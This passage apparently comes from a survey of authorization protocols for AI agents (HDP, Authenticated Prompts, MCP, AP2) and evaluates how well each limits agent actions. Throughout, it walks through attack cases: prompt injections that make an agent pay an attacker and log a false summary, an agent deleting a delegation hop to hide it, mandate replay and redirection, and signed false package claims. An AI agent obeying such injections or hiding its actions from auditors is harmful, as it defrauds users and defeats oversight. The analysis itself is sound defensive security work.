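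The token has no field for the recipient or for the key of the agent that may use it, so within a session it is a bearer token. Any agent in the session with a copy can present it until it expires, by default after 24 hours. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. In version 0.1 the issuer's key also signs every hop, so a hop signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent produced it. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version.

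Removing a hop makes verification fail only if a later hop remains, although Dalugoda writes that removing any hop does. If an agent deletes the last of three hops, the first two signatures still verify because they don't cover the third, and the numbering has no gap. An agent could use this to hide a delegation or to get back under the limit on hops.

HDP records the scope but doesn't enforce it, and Dalugoda acknowledges that HDP doesn't prevent prompt injection. If a hidden instruction makes an agent pay Mallory without adding a hop, an auditor may later notice the missing record. But if the agent adds a hop with the summary "paying the electricity bill", all the signatures will be valid and the protocol can't detect that the summary is false.

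### Authenticated prompts and their proofs

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, combine a signed history with rules that software enforces. When an agent derives a new prompt from an earlier one, the new prompt carries the text and signature of its parent and of the root prompt, which holds the user's original request. It also carries a policy with a set of allowed resources, A, and a set of denied resources, D:

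A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_organization

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_organization

For other constraints, such as a limit on the number of requests, the strictest one applies. If Alice's request allows an agent to read her bills and pay the electricity company, and the payment tool allows only payments, the prompt for that tool allows only payments to the electricity company. A checkpoint in front of each tool verifies the signature and applies the policy.

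Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems: permissions never grow along a chain of prompts, a denied resource stays denied, the chain can't exceed a fixed length, and no later prompt can reach a resource that the root prompt denied. The proofs are short because an intersection can't contain anything missing from the parent's set, and the checkpoint rejects chains that are too long. These guarantees hold even if an attacker controls the agent, but they concern only the policy. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that the signatures and policies don't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and that somebody still has to write a complete policy.

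One of their examples shows how easily a policy can have a gap. An agent searches for "auth", lists a folder and tries to read a file called cred.txt, which the pattern \*credential\* is supposed to block. Under the usual wildcard rules, the pattern matches only names that contain "credential", so it would miss this file. Only the list of allowed resources could stop the agent.

The signatures do little against an injection that the agent obeys. Mallory's hidden text is unsigned, but the agent writes the next prompt and signs it with its own key. The agent also signs the root prompt, so that signature shows only what the agent recorded as Alice's request. An optional final check uses a language model to score how far a prompt has drifted from the root prompt.

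The same system protects an agent's memory with a hash chain:

H_(n+1) = SHA256(H_n || signature on the tool call || result)

This chain resembles the cumulative hash that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues proposed for SSH. It exposes later changes to the history, and a sequence number in each call prevents replay. However, the chain still records a web page with a hidden instruction as a genuine result.

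Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting 100% of representative attacks in six categories, with no false alarms and an overhead of 1.8%. They call the categories exhaustive but defer the full evaluation details until after acceptance, so the detection rate is weak evidence about attacks they didn't choose.

### Access tokens for one named server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a narrower rule for the access tokens that agents use to reach tools. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an agent's client software to name the intended server when it requests a token. The server must reject any token not issued for it.

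Suppose Alice's agent uses one MCP server to fetch bills and another to reach her bank. If Mallory controls the first server, she receives the agent's token for it but can't use that token at the bank's server. MCP also forbids a server from passing a client's token to another service, so the server must obtain a separate one.

MCP also protects the code that the authorization server gives the client to exchange for a token. The client includes the hash of a random secret in its initial request and reveals the secret when it redeems the code. Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret.

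Like an end-point binding, the server's name is the same for every session and task. An attacker who steals a token for the bank's server from the agent's storage can still use it at that server, so MCP recommends short-lived tokens. The rule also doesn't stop Alice's own agent from using a valid token for a payment she never requested. Not every MCP server uses tokens, since authorization was optional in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

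### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in 2025, covers more of the fields. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance will continue standardizing it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which authorizes a purchase, and a payment mandate, which authorizes the payment for it. If Alice is present, she approves the final version of each on a screen that no language model controls. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she approves open mandates that set limits, and the agent then signs closed mandates for a particular purchase.

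In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user allows an agent to spend up to $200 on one pair of shoes from a named shop within an hour:

1. The user approves the open mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key.
2. The shop signs a checkout for one pair at $199.
3. The agent puts a hash of the signed checkout into both closed mandates. It adds a hash that links each one to its open mandate, and signs them with its secret key.
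4. The credential provider, which controls access to the user's card, verifies the payment mandates and releases a payment token.
5. The shop verifies the checkout mandates and takes the payment.

Another agent can't use the open mandates without the secret key. If somebody combines the payment mandate with another checkout, the hashes don't match. An agent also can't attach a closed mandate to an open one with looser limits. The shop compares the checkout hash with its latest version of the checkout, so a mandate from an earlier checkout fails. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry these mandates, the term for this is a nested binding, because one signature covers another.

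The weakest protection is against reuse. An agent could apply the same open mandates to two separate checkouts for the same shoes, each within the limits. AP2 forbids this but leaves enforcement largely to the agent's own software, even though it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but are not required to.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, had criticized an earlier version of AP2 for leaving such checks to each deployment. Their remedy is a verifier between the agent and the payment service that compares a hash of the context with one in the signed mandate:

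context hash = SHA256(task || agent || merchant || scope)

The verifier also accepts each mandate's nonce only once, because the hash doesn't stop an agent from reusing a mandate to pay the same merchant twice. The hash is still needed, since an attacker could otherwise take an unused mandate to the wrong merchant. In simulations, the verifier blocked every replay and redirection, while a baseline without either check blocked none. That outcome follows from the design, so the timing is more informative. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second.

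If software joins the formula's fields without separators, two different contexts can get the same hash. For example, task 1 with agent 23 produces the same text as task 12 with agent 3.

The table compares the protections in HDP, MCP's rule and AP2's mandates for purchases in the user's absence.

| Field | HDP 0.1 | MCP's audience rule | AP2 mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | None | One named server | The shop that signed the checkout |
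| Task | In words, without enforcement | None | Limits that verifiers check |
| Session | Session ID | None | One checkout |
| Expiry | 24 hours by default | None, though MCP recommends short lifetimes | Short lifetime recommended |
| Single use | None | None | Largely left to the agent |
| Previous link | Signatures over earlier hops | None | Hash of the open mandate |
| Proof of key possession | None | None | Agent's signature |

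AP2 doesn't yet specify how one shopping agent can delegate a mandate to another, which is the situation HDP was designed for.

### From authorized words to actions

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key authorized certain words, but not that the agent's later action follows from them or that they express what the person wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high-risk. In one of these, an attacker manipulates what the agent reads before anyone signs a mandate. For example, Mallory might plant false product information that leads Alice's agent to choose the wrong shoes, and the signatures of the shop, Alice and the agent could all still be valid. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and uses the limits in the mandates to cap the damage.

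Signing the information an agent reads doesn't solve this either. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave agents 72 choices between two software packages. One package's description contained no instructions, but it made a false statement about the other package, for example that its developers had stopped maintaining it. The attack succeeded in all 72 cases without a defence, and in 69 when the publisher's valid signature was added. In half the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Success rates varied widely by model, from zero to almost 100% across thirteen other agents, with an average of 50.7%.

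The signature was genuine because the publisher had written the description. Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher is entitled to make claims about the package in question. Software can look up who owns a package without deciding whether the claim is true. When used to select which descriptions to edit, the check stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. It doesn't stop publishers from lying about their own products.

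### Checking an agent's reasons against facts

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that an agent submit a form with each tool call, stating the call's purpose, its expected effect, the permissions it needs and any untrusted sources in the agent's context. The server compares these claims with its own records of the user's request, the tool, the current policy and the proposed call.

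If a claim contradicts an important fact, the server refuses the call. If information is missing or uncertain, it sends the call to a person for review. Otherwise the call can proceed, subject to the usual permission checks. The explanation can never give the agent more authority, even if it is false but persuasive.

For an amount of money, the server requires:

amount in the call ≤ amount in the explanation ≤ amount in the record of the user's request

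Suppose Alice allows up to £100 for her electricity bill, which comes to £80. If an injection raises the payment to £95 but the agent's explanation still gives £80 as the maximum, the server refuses the payment because it exceeds that maximum. If the amount is £500 in both the call and the explanation, the server refuses because it exceeds Alice's limit. But if the amount is £95 in both, the amounts pass the check, even though Alice owes only £80. The server can catch that error only if its own records contain the correct bill amount.

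Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and their program gave the specified result in every one, including 96 that it had to refuse because they contained serious contradictions. This is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but not that agents will write accurate explanations. When hosted language models generated the explanations, the results matched the expected ones in only 152 of 224 attempts. In a separate test based on AgentDojo, existing controls had already kept all 12 attacks from running immediately, and the new check added an outright refusal.

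### Tasks that resist exact limits

Creating the server's record of the request means turning ordinary language into exact limits, which is difficult. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and count this gap between what people say and what they delegate among the problems specific to agents. They argue that holding a valid credential doesn't establish that a particular action falls within the intended task. They also found that how to limit the combined effect of many actions remains largely unresolved. For example, ten payments of £80 might each be permissible even if the £800 total isn't.

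Paying a bill is an easy case because the payee, amount and invoice number define the task. AP2's documentation gives a harder example: "buy 2 tickets to this concert as soon as they become available", close to the main stage and for no more than $1000. A mandate can enforce the price limit and the choice of seller. It can also list acceptable products by ID number, but the tickets may not have ID numbers until they go on sale. None of AP2's standard limits expresses "close to the main stage".

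Developers can define new limits, but each needs an exact rule for evaluating it. If the rule allows only the first ten rows, the agent can't buy seats in row 11 at half the price, even if Alice would have preferred them. AP2 also lets a merchant that can't resolve a limit ask Alice to return and approve the specific tickets. Her approval then covers what the agent will buy, but she has to be available when the tickets go on sale, which she used an agent to avoid.
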